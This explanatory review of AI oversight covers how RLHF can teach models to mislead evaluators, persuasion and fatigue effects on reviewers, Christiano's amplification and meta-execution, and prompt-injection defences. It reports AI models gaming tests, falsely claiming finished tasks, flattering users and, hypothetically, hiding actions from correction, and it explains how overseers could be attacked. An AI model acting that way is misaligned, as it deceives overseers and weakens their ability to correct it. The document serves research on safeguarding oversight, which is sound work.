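In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found a more serious problem. The training program cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions had no answer in the remaining text, so the reading model could seldom have learned to answer correctly. The reward model was given none of the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether the answer was right.

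Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, along with the reward. When they kept the newer model but removed the story text again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models for the other two conditions. In programming, the code cut off roughly a third of the problems and limited answer length, which may have encouraged the dense programs that evaluators found hard to read.

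Wen and colleagues replied that the information was missing by design, because real evaluators also lack the time to check long documents. Their critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the incentive has a much weaker effect in ordinary training than in the experiment.

The critique is persuasive about ordinary training, where a developer would normally give the reward model the information it needs. The experiment is better evidence about cases where the reward cannot depend on correctness. There, a model learned to be convincing, and real people accepted more of its mistakes. A reviewer deciding whether a new model is scheming may be in a similar position even if the code has no fault, because no document contains the answer. But the table's percentages are a poor guide to how often such a reviewer would be misled.

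Evidence from ordinary use also suggests that people can approve of outputs that harm their judgement. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review two examples in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. In the first, sycophantic models, which agree with people too readily, sided with users more often than human judges of the same situations did, and users preferred and trusted these models more than less sycophantic ones. In the second, researchers studied real conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. In some, users' beliefs, values or actions became less well matched to reality, and users tended to rate these conversations favourably. These people were not overseers, but users do part of an overseer's job when a company trains models on their ratings.

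### Why the remaining errors are hard to catch

Bowkis and colleagues argue that when AI agents write safety research, training them on reviewers' approval would remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. A second review after training offers little protection if the new reviewers miss the same kinds of errors as the reviewers whose judgements trained the agents.

A reviewer can catch a smaller share of an AI's errors after the AI is trained further, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. Suppose a batch of reports contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and the reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, or 76 in total. Training then removes 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, so the next batch contains 8 obvious and 16 subtle errors. At the same catch rates, the reviewer catches about 10 of these 24 errors,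 so the share caught falls from 76% to 43%.

Fewer errors get past the reviewer in the second batch, so this kind of selection can be an improvement. But the number of errors found has fallen by 86%, while the number missed has fallen by only 43%. A company that uses the first figure to estimate the second will think its research is much safer than it is. The outcome is even worse if training makes the remaining errors more convincing, as it did in the reading experiment.

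Bowkis and colleagues cite mistakes by models from the first half of 2026 as early signs. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues did not test whether training replaces such errors with less visible ones.

They also doubt that expertise is enough to prevent the problem. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Most sciences can correct such errors by trying again, but a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful model is safe may release it before anyone discovers the mistake.

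### How strongly AI can persuade people

An agent that learns to win approval may do so through its arguments, and recent experiments show that AI systems can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 members of the public. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 0–100 scale, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

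The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control conversations did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Most of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and an AI by about 21 pence.

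AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can present. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

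Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants felt that the partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly linked as accurate ones to participants feeling that they had learned a lot.

This is more worrying for oversight than the change in opinions, since policy questions often have no agreed right answer and a new opinion may be a better one. AI-written research can also contain far more claims than anyone has time to check. The participants lacked a professional reviewer's sources, tools and duty to look for mistakes, so their results may not apply to trained overseers. The participants also heard from only one persuader, so the experiments did not test AI debate, in which an opponent could point out the false claims.

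The same methods can improve judgement. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports conversations in which an AI argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. An AI that supplied facts and counterarguments reduced belief by 11.6 points without being told to persuade, about as much as one that was told to. An AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument had a much smaller effect. Another version of the experiment warned participants that the AI would try to persuade them. Belief still fell by 9.1 points, with no detectable weakening from the warning. Knowing that an agent is seeking approval may therefore do little to protect a reviewer from its arguments, though people might react differently to a warning that some of the facts are false.

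### Lasting effects of persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments replied, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

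Other studies found larger effects over shorter periods. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) cites David Rand, a senior author of the experiments, as reporting that about half of the chatbots' effect on voters remained after one month in Britain and a third in the United States. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations that made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, though similar attempts to increase their confidence failed. A loss of confidence could matter for oversight even if the person's opinion stays the same, because a reviewer who correctly suspects that a test is flawed may no longer feel sure enough to reject a report based on it.

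These follow-ups measured the effect that remained after brief contact, usually one conversation per issue. But an overseer may read new arguments every day, before the effect of earlier ones has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question, since they might maintain a change of opinion or add to it.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) comes closer to testing long exposure. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of an economic policy whenever the topic arose. The second group used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations,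 equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

It would be a mistake to conclude that slow exposure is safe. The two kinds of persuasion differed in several ways besides their pace:

- The covert chatbot argued only when the policy came up, which may have been rare, while the open conversation was devoted to persuasion.
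- The covert chatbot had to fit its arguments into conversations about other things, while the open one could make a full case.
- Arguments from the early weeks had time to fade. The open conversation came after the eight weeks, so its effect had probably had less time to do so.

A test of pace alone would present the same arguments equally openly to two groups, to one in a single sitting and to the other over eight weeks, and measure both after the same delay. A safety reviewer's situation would still be different, because the reviewer reads long, open arguments on one subject for months. None of these experiments combined large amounts of persuasion with long exposure.

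Velez and colleagues think that survey experiments probably overstate the threat to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that AI's success at persuading people in studies has not carried over to the real world, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies could use it. Both arguments are weaker for overseers than for voters, because an overseer has to read the agents' case to judge it, while a voter can ignore a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that it is hard to get 14 minutes of close attention from people outside a paid study, but companies pay overseers for much more than that.

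### Fatigue and complacency

Repeated exposure to AI outputs can affect overseers even if every output is honest. Mitchell and colleagues sum up their review with the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". The phrase covers several problems, some easier to recover from than others. A tired reviewer may need only a night's sleep. A complacent reviewer can still find errors but has stopped looking for them, and one who has lost skill may need weeks of practice.

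Many AI agents ask for permission before they act. Mitchell and colleagues describe *approval fatigue*, in which people who see many such requests stop paying attention to what they are approving. Much of their evidence comes from users' own accounts. They also cite research on experienced software developers, who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators who made the same assumption about tests accepted incorrect programs.

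Clinicians' responses to computer reminders provide firmer evidence. Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied reminders and drug warnings sent to 112 primary care clinicians in the United States. The clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats. The researchers found no sign that clinicians gradually stopped responding to a newly introduced alert. This suggests that too many alerts at once can make people less responsive without doing lasting harm, and that sending fewer might solve the problem. The comparison with AI oversight is imperfect because the overloaded clinicians ignored the computer, while an overloaded reviewer may approve whatever an agent proposes.

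*Complacency* is a failure to check a system that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked people without pilot training to do several flight-simulator tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engines. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when its reliability kept changing. People who had only the engines to watch caught nearly all the failures, so those doing several tasks were able to see the failures they missed but were attending to other tasks.

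A consistently reliable research agent could have the same effect on a reviewer with a queue of other work. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to produce so much research that reviewers will face pressure to work quickly. The simulator experiment used short sessions and untrained people, so it did not show whether complacency would grow over months or whether professional reviewers would be less prone to it.

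### Loss of skill

People may also lose skills that they leave to AI. The clearest evidence from trained professionals comes from Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths, the doctors used it for only some procedures. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

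Before the change, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the procedures they did without AI. Afterwards, the rate in procedures without AI was 22.4%, about a fifth lower. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI to direct their attention, and so searched less well without it.

The study was observational, so other changes could have contributed to the decline. The patients in the two periods were different people, and their doctors may have been busier in the later period. Nobody knew how many adenomas the doctors had missed in either group. The study shows that performance without AI fell while the doctors were also using AI elsewhere, but not how long the decline would last if they stopped using it.

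The doctors used AI as an assistant and did not oversee it, but in amplification people do both. If AI helpers do most of the searching for flaws, the reviewer may become worse at noticing flaws the helpers miss. The reviewer's assisted verdicts could improve at the same time, so a company that measured only those verdicts would not detect this decline.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that such effects are modest and will fade as people get used to AI, as they did with search engines. They reply that judging a page of search results is much easier than following an agent's plan while it acts, and that agents may improve faster than people can adapt. They also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity, but a brain measurement during essay writing is weak evidence about skill at oversight. The colonoscopy results are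 more relevant because they concern experts' performance at their own job, though three months is too short to rule out later adaptation.

### Standards that drift as the mix of cases changes

People's standards can also change because some kinds of case become rarer. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots that ranged from very purple to very blue and asked whether each was blue. Participants for whom the share of blue dots fell from half to 6% began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The effect remained when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they offered money for consistent answers.

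The team found the same pattern in judgements closer to a reviewer's work. As threatening faces became rare, participants saw more neutral faces as threatening. In another experiment, people deciding whether to allow proposed scientific studies began to reject harmless ones when unethical ones became rare. Most participants had no special training. The experiments measured changes within a session, not whether the new standard lasted.

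If training removes the worst errors from AI-written research, a reviewer might therefore start treating minor weaknesses as serious flaws. The increase in votes rejecting both answers on Chatbot Arena fits this pattern, though rising expectations would also produce it. The reverse can also happen. When blue dots became more common in one of Levari and colleagues' experiments, people called fewer borderline dots blue. A reviewer who has spent weeks reading very poor reports might likewise become too lenient towards a mediocre one.

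When people must search for something hidden, however, they miss it more often if it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for target objects in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything tend to give up sooner and report that nothing is there.

These results are compatible because the tasks are different. People could see each dot and only had to decide what to call it, but in the image search they had to find the object first. Reviewing a research report can involve both tasks. As flawed reports become rarer, a reviewer may raise more objections to visible but harmless imperfections and also miss more of the serious errors hidden in the code. The total number of objections could stay the same while their quality falls. Nobody in these studies judged AI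 research, so this is a prediction from simpler tasks.

### How degraded judgement could shape the next system

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could carry an overseer's mistakes into later systems. A tired overseer accepts explanations because they read smoothly. The company counts these approvals as successes, so training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These give the overseer even less reason to look closely, so the next round of approvals is worse.

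Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk but report no experiment that tests all of it. The studies of clinicians and flight simulators support the idea that heavy workloads and reliable automation reduce people's attention. Wen and colleagues' results support the idea that a poor reward can produce more misleading outputs, though their training setup had faults. To test the connection, researchers could train one system on verdicts from the start of reviewers' shifts and another on verdicts from the end. Fresh reviewers who did not know which system was which could then check both systems' work for errors the researchers already knew about. If they missed more of the errors made by the system trained on late verdicts, that would be direct evidence that fatigue in one group of overseers can make the next group's job harder.

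## Limiting how much a single overseer sees

If long contact with an AI's arguments can mislead a reviewer, a company could divide each report among many reviewers so that nobody reads enough of it to be misled. Paul Christiano began developing a version of this idea for amplification in 2016. In his proposal, a group answers hard questions while each member sees only small pieces that the company has good reason to think are safe. He supported it mainly with argument, and the recent experiments that come closest to testing it used AI systems instead of human overseers.

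### Why more copies do not stop an attack

A majority vote among three reviewers would be the simplest protection, but it removes only the errors they do not share. If each reviewer fails on 1% of reports for unrelated reasons, the majority fails on about 0.03%, but if one argument fools all three on the same 1% of reports, the majority still fails on 1%. Voting can even increase the error rate. An argument that fools each reviewer 60% of the time, independently, fools a majority of three about 65% of the time.

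Christiano treats chance failures and attacks as two separate problems. *Reliability amplification* combines overseers into a group that fails less often by chance, and *security amplification* combines them into a group that is harder to attack than any one member. Amplification needs reliability amplification because consulting more helpers makes it more likely that at least one will fail. If a reviewer relies on ten helpers and each has a 1% chance of turning against the task, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one of them will.

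To make decisions more reliable, Christiano suggested that three agents discuss a decision and each propose an action. They then vote for every proposal they find acceptable, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. If one agent is malicious, the other two need only recognise good proposals somewhat better than chance for the group to improve on a single agent. The scheme has limits that ordinary error correction does not. If a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agents cannot tell which of the others' answers are good, no vote can push the failure rate below 1%. A malicious agent that is much cleverer than the other two could also persuade them to support a bad proposal.

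Voting works very well when each step has a checkable right answer. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a language model solving the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. A system that gets 1% of steps wrong would typically fail after about 100 steps. The researchers split the puzzle into the smallest possible subtasks, took a vote among several attempts at each one, and flagged suspicious answers to reduce the errors that attempts shared. Their system completed more than a million steps without a mistake.

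Shared errors are harder to remove when nobody can define the right answer exactly. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that groups of reward models did better than single ones, but AI systems still found outputs that the groups scored too highly. The reward models in a group made similar errors, so when one was fooled, the others did not correct it. In the extreme case, the reviewers are all copies of one reviewer, and the same argument fools every copy.

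### Splitting a question into safe parts

Security amplification tries to keep any one member from meeting the whole attack. Christiano calls anything that someone can ask over a text channel a *query*. He imagines a person who picks queries at random, using every method they can think of that is not deliberately malicious. They might sometimes type random characters, sometimes ask about an event in their own life, and sometimes take a smaller question that comes up while answering a larger one. If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces query Q, the *complexity* of Q is

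k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A query that turns up once in 1,000 picks has a complexity of about 10 bits, and one that turns up once in a million has about 20. Complexity here means rarity, so a short string of nonsense can be more complex than a long but common question. It also measures how much searching it takes to find a particular query. For example, an agent that writes 5,000 drafts and submits the one the reviewer will like best applies about 12 bits of selection.

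Christiano hoped that the simplest query that works as an attack on one overseer (with complexity kᴬ) would be more complex than the *foundational* level (k⁰), at which queries are too simple to split any further. Suppose, for example, that the simplest attack has 60 bits and that overseers can split any question until its parts have 25 bits or fewer. A 70-bit query that would corrupt one overseer then reaches the group only in pieces too simple to corrupt anyone. An attacker has to find a more complex query that still works after being split. Christiano hoped to repeat the process with groups made of groups, until the simplest attack was too complex for anyone to find.

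He did not claim to have shown that this works. He was certain that his definition of complexity was not the right one and expected someone to find a better one. The argument also needs a method of splitting, evidence that the simplest queries are safe, and a reason to believe that a group will behave well if its members do.

That last condition can fail even if nobody meets an attack. Christiano's example is a group that asks "What does the user want?", gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each question seems innocent, but the second can produce a plan that exploits mistakes in the description or stops the user from correcting them. In a discussion with Wei Dai and William Saunders, Christiano suggested asking instead what to do *given* that this is the group's best guess about the user's values, which leaves room to find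 out more. A group checking safety research could make the same mistake by asking what standard the company uses and then which report would best meet it, which might produce a report designed to pass.

### When a part is simpler than the whole

Splitting helps only if the parts are simpler than the question they came from, and Christiano worked out a condition for this. In his imagined process, the person spends half their picks on one strategy. They choose a random query, consider how to answer it, and take one of its N subqueries. Suppose that subquery Q′ can arise from several parent queries, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. The chance of using this strategy is 1/2, the chance of starting from parent Qᵢ is µ(Qᵢ), and the chance of then taking Q′ is 1/N. Other strategies can only add to the total, so

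µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

The subquery is simpler than a given parent Q if it is more probable, meaning that µ(Q′) > µ(Q). The inequality above guarantees this whenever

µ(Q) / (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) < 1 / 2N

The left side is the probability that Q was the parent, as judged by someone who sees only the subquery. If a query has 16 subqueries, that probability must be below 1/32. Since 32 is 2⁵, each subquery must leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent.

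Christiano gives the example "When did [a] happen?", where [a] stands for an event. This subquery could come from many questions, such as whether [a] caused the Great Depression or whether the Spanish flu caused [a]. Similarly, "Does this test program match its description?" could come from thousands of safety reports. But if a subquery quotes a whole essay and asks whether it shows that the model is safe, anyone can guess which report it came from, and the person answering it is exposed to everything in the essay.

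The condition shows that splitting a question once makes the parts simpler, but repeated splitting may still not get them below kᴬ, because overseers may eventually find no way to divide a question without revealing its parent question.

### Meta-execution

Christiano proposes *meta-execution*, which splits a line of reasoning among overseers so that none of them sees all of it. The basic unit is a message made of text and *pointers*. An overseer can pass a pointer to someone else or ask a question about its contents without seeing them.

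The first overseer sees something like "What should we do about [report]?", where [report] is a pointer to the full text. They can open a pointer, start a new copy of themselves, send a copy a question and read the reply, or send back an answer of their own. Each action uses part of a fixed budget. The task can be split into parts as small as yes-or-no questions. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by the research organisation Ought, explains that without pointers, copies must pass all information to each other explicitly. The group then could not even sort a list of a million items, because the first copy could not take in the list.

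To show how this might stop an attack, Christiano imagines an overseer who fails completely on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so nobody can screen for it. Suppose the phrase appears in a message to the group:

1. The first overseer does not see the message itself, only "the string with list of characters [x]".
2. Copies divide the characters into words. Each word goes to a copy that sees only that word and can answer questions about it.
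3. Other copies build up the meaning. One handles "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]", another finds that [y] means "does not satisfy [z]", and a third finds that [z] means "is currently performing action [w]".

The group now understands that somebody is not playing solitaire, though no copy has seen the three words together. A thousand-word message can go through this slow process in stages. One round of amplification could divide it into sentences, and the next could divide the sentences into words.

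A copy might still write or think of the fatal phrase while working on the problem. Christiano suggests that overseers vary their wording at random, so that an attacker cannot predict what they will say to each other. The attacker must then create a situation in which a copy is likely to produce the phrase by itself, which should be harder than sending it. If the phrase were as common as "one more", the method could not help, because the overseer would not have been secure enough to start with.

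Persuasive arguments are a harder case, because someone has to judge whether the argument is sound. Christiano suggested having overseers answer questions such as "Does [x] follow from [a] and [b]?" while seeing as little as possible of what the letters stand for. He did not know whether people can judge arguments this way, but said this would be easy to test. Researchers could choose a simple idea, give human overseers questions designed to bring it up, and see whether the group makes good decisions without any member encountering the idea.

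Christiano spent part of a summer experimenting with meta-execution in a programming project, which left him more optimistic about its claims but undecided about its practical use. He later added a note to his proposal saying that he still found the basic approach to security amplification plausible, but that it was now clear meta-execution "on its own can't work". The magic phrase example is therefore best read as an illustration of how splitting could remove a weakness that nobody has found, not as a working defence.

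### How small the pieces would have to be

The hope that k⁰ < kᴬ depends on how complex the simplest attack on a person is. Christiano considered a thoughtful AI researcher who has heard about every danger that others can think of, and asked how many random queries it would take to find one that corrupts the researcher. One person generating a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce about 2 million.

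At that rate, 100 million queries would take ten people 50 years. Christiano guessed that looking for attacks, instead of sampling queries at random, would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often. With a hundredfold gain, ten people could do the equivalent of checking 200 million random queries in a year. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ (100 million) queries would contain no attack, felt "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of a number like 10³⁰, and was unsure where in between attacks would appear. Nobody has run the search, so both figures are guesses. At 10³⁰, ten people would need far more than a billion years even with a thousandfold gain.

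In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders converted these figures into amounts of text and image. He treated them as the number of different inputs that an overseer might receive:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs (probably safe) | 10³⁰ possible inputs (probably unsafe) |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
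| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |

The two rows for words differ so much because typical English is predictable. Most strings of ten words never occur in ordinary writing, so a limit of 10⁸ inputs allows ten words only if they form the kind of sentence people usually write.

In a 2022 essay on amplification, David Udell cites Saunders for the claim that Christiano considers a sentence of about six common English words guaranteed to be safe. Saunders does not give that figure, and the only six in his list is for pixels. Six words of typical English do fit within the limit, because at Saunders's rate they allow only about 60,000 possibilities. But if an attacker can choose any six words from the 1,000 most common, there are 10¹⁸ possibilities, ten billion times the number Christiano felt safe with. The claim therefore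 holds only if something keeps unusual sentences out, and even then "guaranteed" is too strong, because Christiano was reporting how confident he felt.

The limit also has to cover everything that one copy of the overseer sees. A commenter on Udell's essay pointed out that a series of short messages could convert an overseer, since the first only has to prompt a question whose answer continues the conversion. Two replies with 10,000 possible values each make 10⁸ combinations. Saunders therefore counts the replies to subqueries, along with the original question, as part of an overseer's input.

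### What overseers lose

Saunders distinguishes high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth oversight. In *high-bandwidth oversight*, a person has between 15 minutes and a day to work on a task, reads as much as they can in that time, and sees their helpers' answers. In *low-bandwidth oversight*, each person or copy of a person may see only inputs from a small set that the company can test. High-bandwidth oversight resembles ordinary work, and a company could try some version of it today. But each added copy makes it more likely that one of them will encounter an attack, and a corrupted copy could pass the attack on to others.

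Under low-bandwidth oversight, a human overseer may no longer be necessary. If there are only 100 million possible inputs, a company could record a person's response to each one and replace the person with a *lookup table*, a list that stores an answer for every input. At 30 seconds per answer, recording it would take about 500 years of one person's working time. Fatigue and changing standards would not affect the table's answers. However, the table would preserve the person's mistakes, and it would contain only what the person managed to express in response to tiny inputs. By Saunders's argument, anyone who doubts that copies of this table could together judge safety research should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could.

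Limiting what each overseer sees can rule out skills that people have but cannot explain. Wei Dai gave the example of a translator who has learned from many pairs of English and French sentences and can use this knowledge only by reading a whole sentence and seeing what comes to mind. Christiano accepted that the translation would get worse if nobody could see the whole sentence. He wrote that after enough rounds of splitting, the group might not know French at all and would have to fall back on advice such as consulting a dictionary.

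In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argued that the same loss would affect the wish to help. An AI is *corrigible*, roughly speaking, if it helps people and leaves them in control. To split up a request helpfully, a person draws on years of experience of what people mean and what they would object to, and much of this is as hard to explain as the translator's skill. Dai expected overseers who see only a small part of a task to take requests too literally, because noticing that a sentence is ambiguous takes a good grasp of the language. A safety reviewer who suspects a report because its results look too neat may be using the same kind of skill, and might notice nothing odd if shown only a single result.

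Saunders described a trade-off in how much each overseer sees. Overseers who see more can be more competent but may stop trying to help if they encounter an attack. Overseers who see very little may keep good intentions but lack the competence to act on them. He was uncertain whether any amount in between would leave overseers with both enough competence and good enough intentions.

A high-bandwidth overseer can address a new philosophical question by reading a summary and using their judgement. In low-bandwidth oversight, no copy of the overseer can take in such a summary, so Saunders thinks developers would first have to write down a procedure for answering such questions, from which the AI would then learn. To choose a theory of rational decision, for example, the procedure would need criteria for a good theory, a range of theories to consider and an initial estimate of how plausible each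 is. In the case of the reviewer who came to believe that deleting a test model may wrong it, the company would need explicit rules for weighing moral arguments before the question arose.

### Whether small pieces could be enough

Christiano's answer to the loss of skill is that the group only needs to start with a *universal* core of simple operations, rather than every human ability. A core is universal if enough copies using it could in principle reason their way to any level of ability. A group that had lost its French could relearn the language by studying dictionaries, translations and human translators. He acknowledged that using outside information carries risks too, but hoped this approach would at least keep those risks separate from the training of the system.

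Dai replied that this leads back to the original problem. A group that asks large questions of a human translator, or of an expert on what users want, risks corrupting that person and learning from the corrupted answers, but a group that asks only tiny questions will not get the knowledge it needs. Dai also asked why the method needs people at all. If AI researchers have to train overseers to follow explicit steps, the overseers become "human transistors", and a programmer could program a computer to follow the steps instead.

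Christiano saw two advantages in keeping amplification. The first, which he thought was more important, is that repeated amplification and distillation could produce a fast approximation of a written procedure that might work but take impossibly long to run. The second is that people who see only small inputs can still express much more than a programmer can write by hand. If amplification worked well, he thought there was about a 50% chance that it would use an explicit core that people understand and a 50% chance that it would use a messier one learned from people.

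Christiano also separated incompetence from bad intentions. In one of Dai's examples, a user asks an AI to make money, and it hacks into a bank because it does not know that the user would object. Christiano considered this a mistake that a competent system should avoid, but not a sign that the AI had stopped trying to help. Hiding the hacking to prevent the user from correcting it would be such a sign. He wanted the core to rule out that kind of behaviour from the start and to become better at understanding people as the group grew. But he agreed that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguities and errors. This is a serious concession for a company deciding whether to release a model, because a well-meaning group that misses a flaw can approve the same dangerous system as a corrupted one.

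Christiano did not think every philosophical question needed an answer in advance. People start with informal ideas about what they value and make them more precise over time, and he expected the AI to do the same. It could also admit it did not know, or leave a question to someone else. Dai objected that the AI would need considerable philosophical skill to recognise when its methods were failing. Christiano agreed that recognising one's own errors may be hard, but saw no reason to expect consistent overconfidence. He accepted that moral progress might fall behind other kinds of progress if people could not automate it.

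Christiano's most concrete support is a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving's work on debate. Two players try to convince a judge about what a picture shows, and the judge cannot see the picture. One player says it shows a cat because it has pointy ears. When the other disputes this, the first supports the claim with simpler ones, such as that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background. If they come to disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano played three rounds and believed that an honest player could win quite easily. He took this as strong evidence that a group could classify an image by working in the opposite direction, from pixels to lines to ears to a cat.

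The game addresses the translation problem directly, since recognising a cat is also a skill that people cannot fully explain. But both players could see the whole picture, and presumably recognised the animal before they looked for reasons. The game therefore suggests that a judge with a tiny view can check a description, but it is weaker evidence that copies with tiny views could find one. Three informal rounds are also very little evidence, and it may be easier to break a cat's ears down into lines than a research report's weaknesses into simple claims.

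Saunders became more nervous about amplification once he understood that Christiano meant it to use low-bandwidth oversight. He warned against finding amplification plausible by picturing capable people with a day to think, then treating Christiano's confidence in a quite different version as further support. He still thought high-bandwidth experiments were useful, because if people cannot split tasks when they see a lot at once, they will not manage it when they see little. If they succeed, researchers can try to split the resulting pieces further. Christiano also thought other techniques might make the final trained system secure even if its high-bandwidth overseers were not.

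### Tests of splitting without the whole

Experiments with language models now provide good evidence that splitting a task can increase ability. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored long inputs outside the model and let it write programs to inspect them and to call itself on short extracts. The system handled inputs more than ten times as long as the model could read at once. With OpenAI's GPT-5, it typically scored 26% higher across four kinds of task than a method that repeatedly condenses the text, and 13% higher than Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at a comparable cost.

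*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a stricter arrangement. The model opens a new workspace for each subproblem, solves it there and passes only the answer back to the step that needed it. The model reads only the current workspace, although the system keeps a record of everything. This is close to amplification as Christiano describes it, but each workspace can hold far more than ten words, enough for the model to use skills that nobody could write down. The experiments measured how well models solved tasks, not whether splitting the work protected them from misleading content.

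The results may also not carry over to judging safety research. Splitting a question into smaller ones would still help as long as each part were easier to judge correctly than the whole, even if experts disagreed about some of the parts. Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far the parts are easier to judge in safety research.

Evidence about security comes from work on *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. A common defence is to have one agent read the material and another act. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the first agent send the second only numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. In its shopping example, the reading agent turned each product review into two whole numbers, one for how strongly the review supported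 the product, on a scale from 0 to 10, and one for how relevant the review was. The buying agent saw these numbers but not the review's text. In the bug-fixing example, the acting agent received details such as the file name, line number and type of bug. Attacks stopped succeeding in all three of the paper's case studies, and the agents remained useful.

This is a small-scale version of low-bandwidth oversight, and it has a similar drawback. The designer must know in advance which facts will matter, because the acting agent cannot ask for details that the form leaves out. A safety reviewer who received only scores could not notice an unexpected kind of flaw unless the form already had a field for it.

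*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) measured how much each part of such a defence contributes. Separating the two agents reduced successful attacks by a factor of 323, and requiring the first agent to write in a structured format eliminated the rest. But 63.7% of the injected instructions still reached the second agent in some form through the first agent's summaries. The format stopped the second agent from acting on these instructions without hiding them, so a future attack might still succeed.

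*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing Christiano's hope that k⁰ < kᴬ. In its design, an Explore Agent reads the untrusted material and sends short hints to a Safe Agent, which takes the actions. The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so each hint needs to contain only what is missing for the next step. The defence assumes that the shortest useful hint is shorter than the shortest successful attack. The team had observed that attacks on the newest models tend to need long passages that gradually persuade the model. On software tasks and tests with several tools, the design blocked attacks and the agents still worked well.

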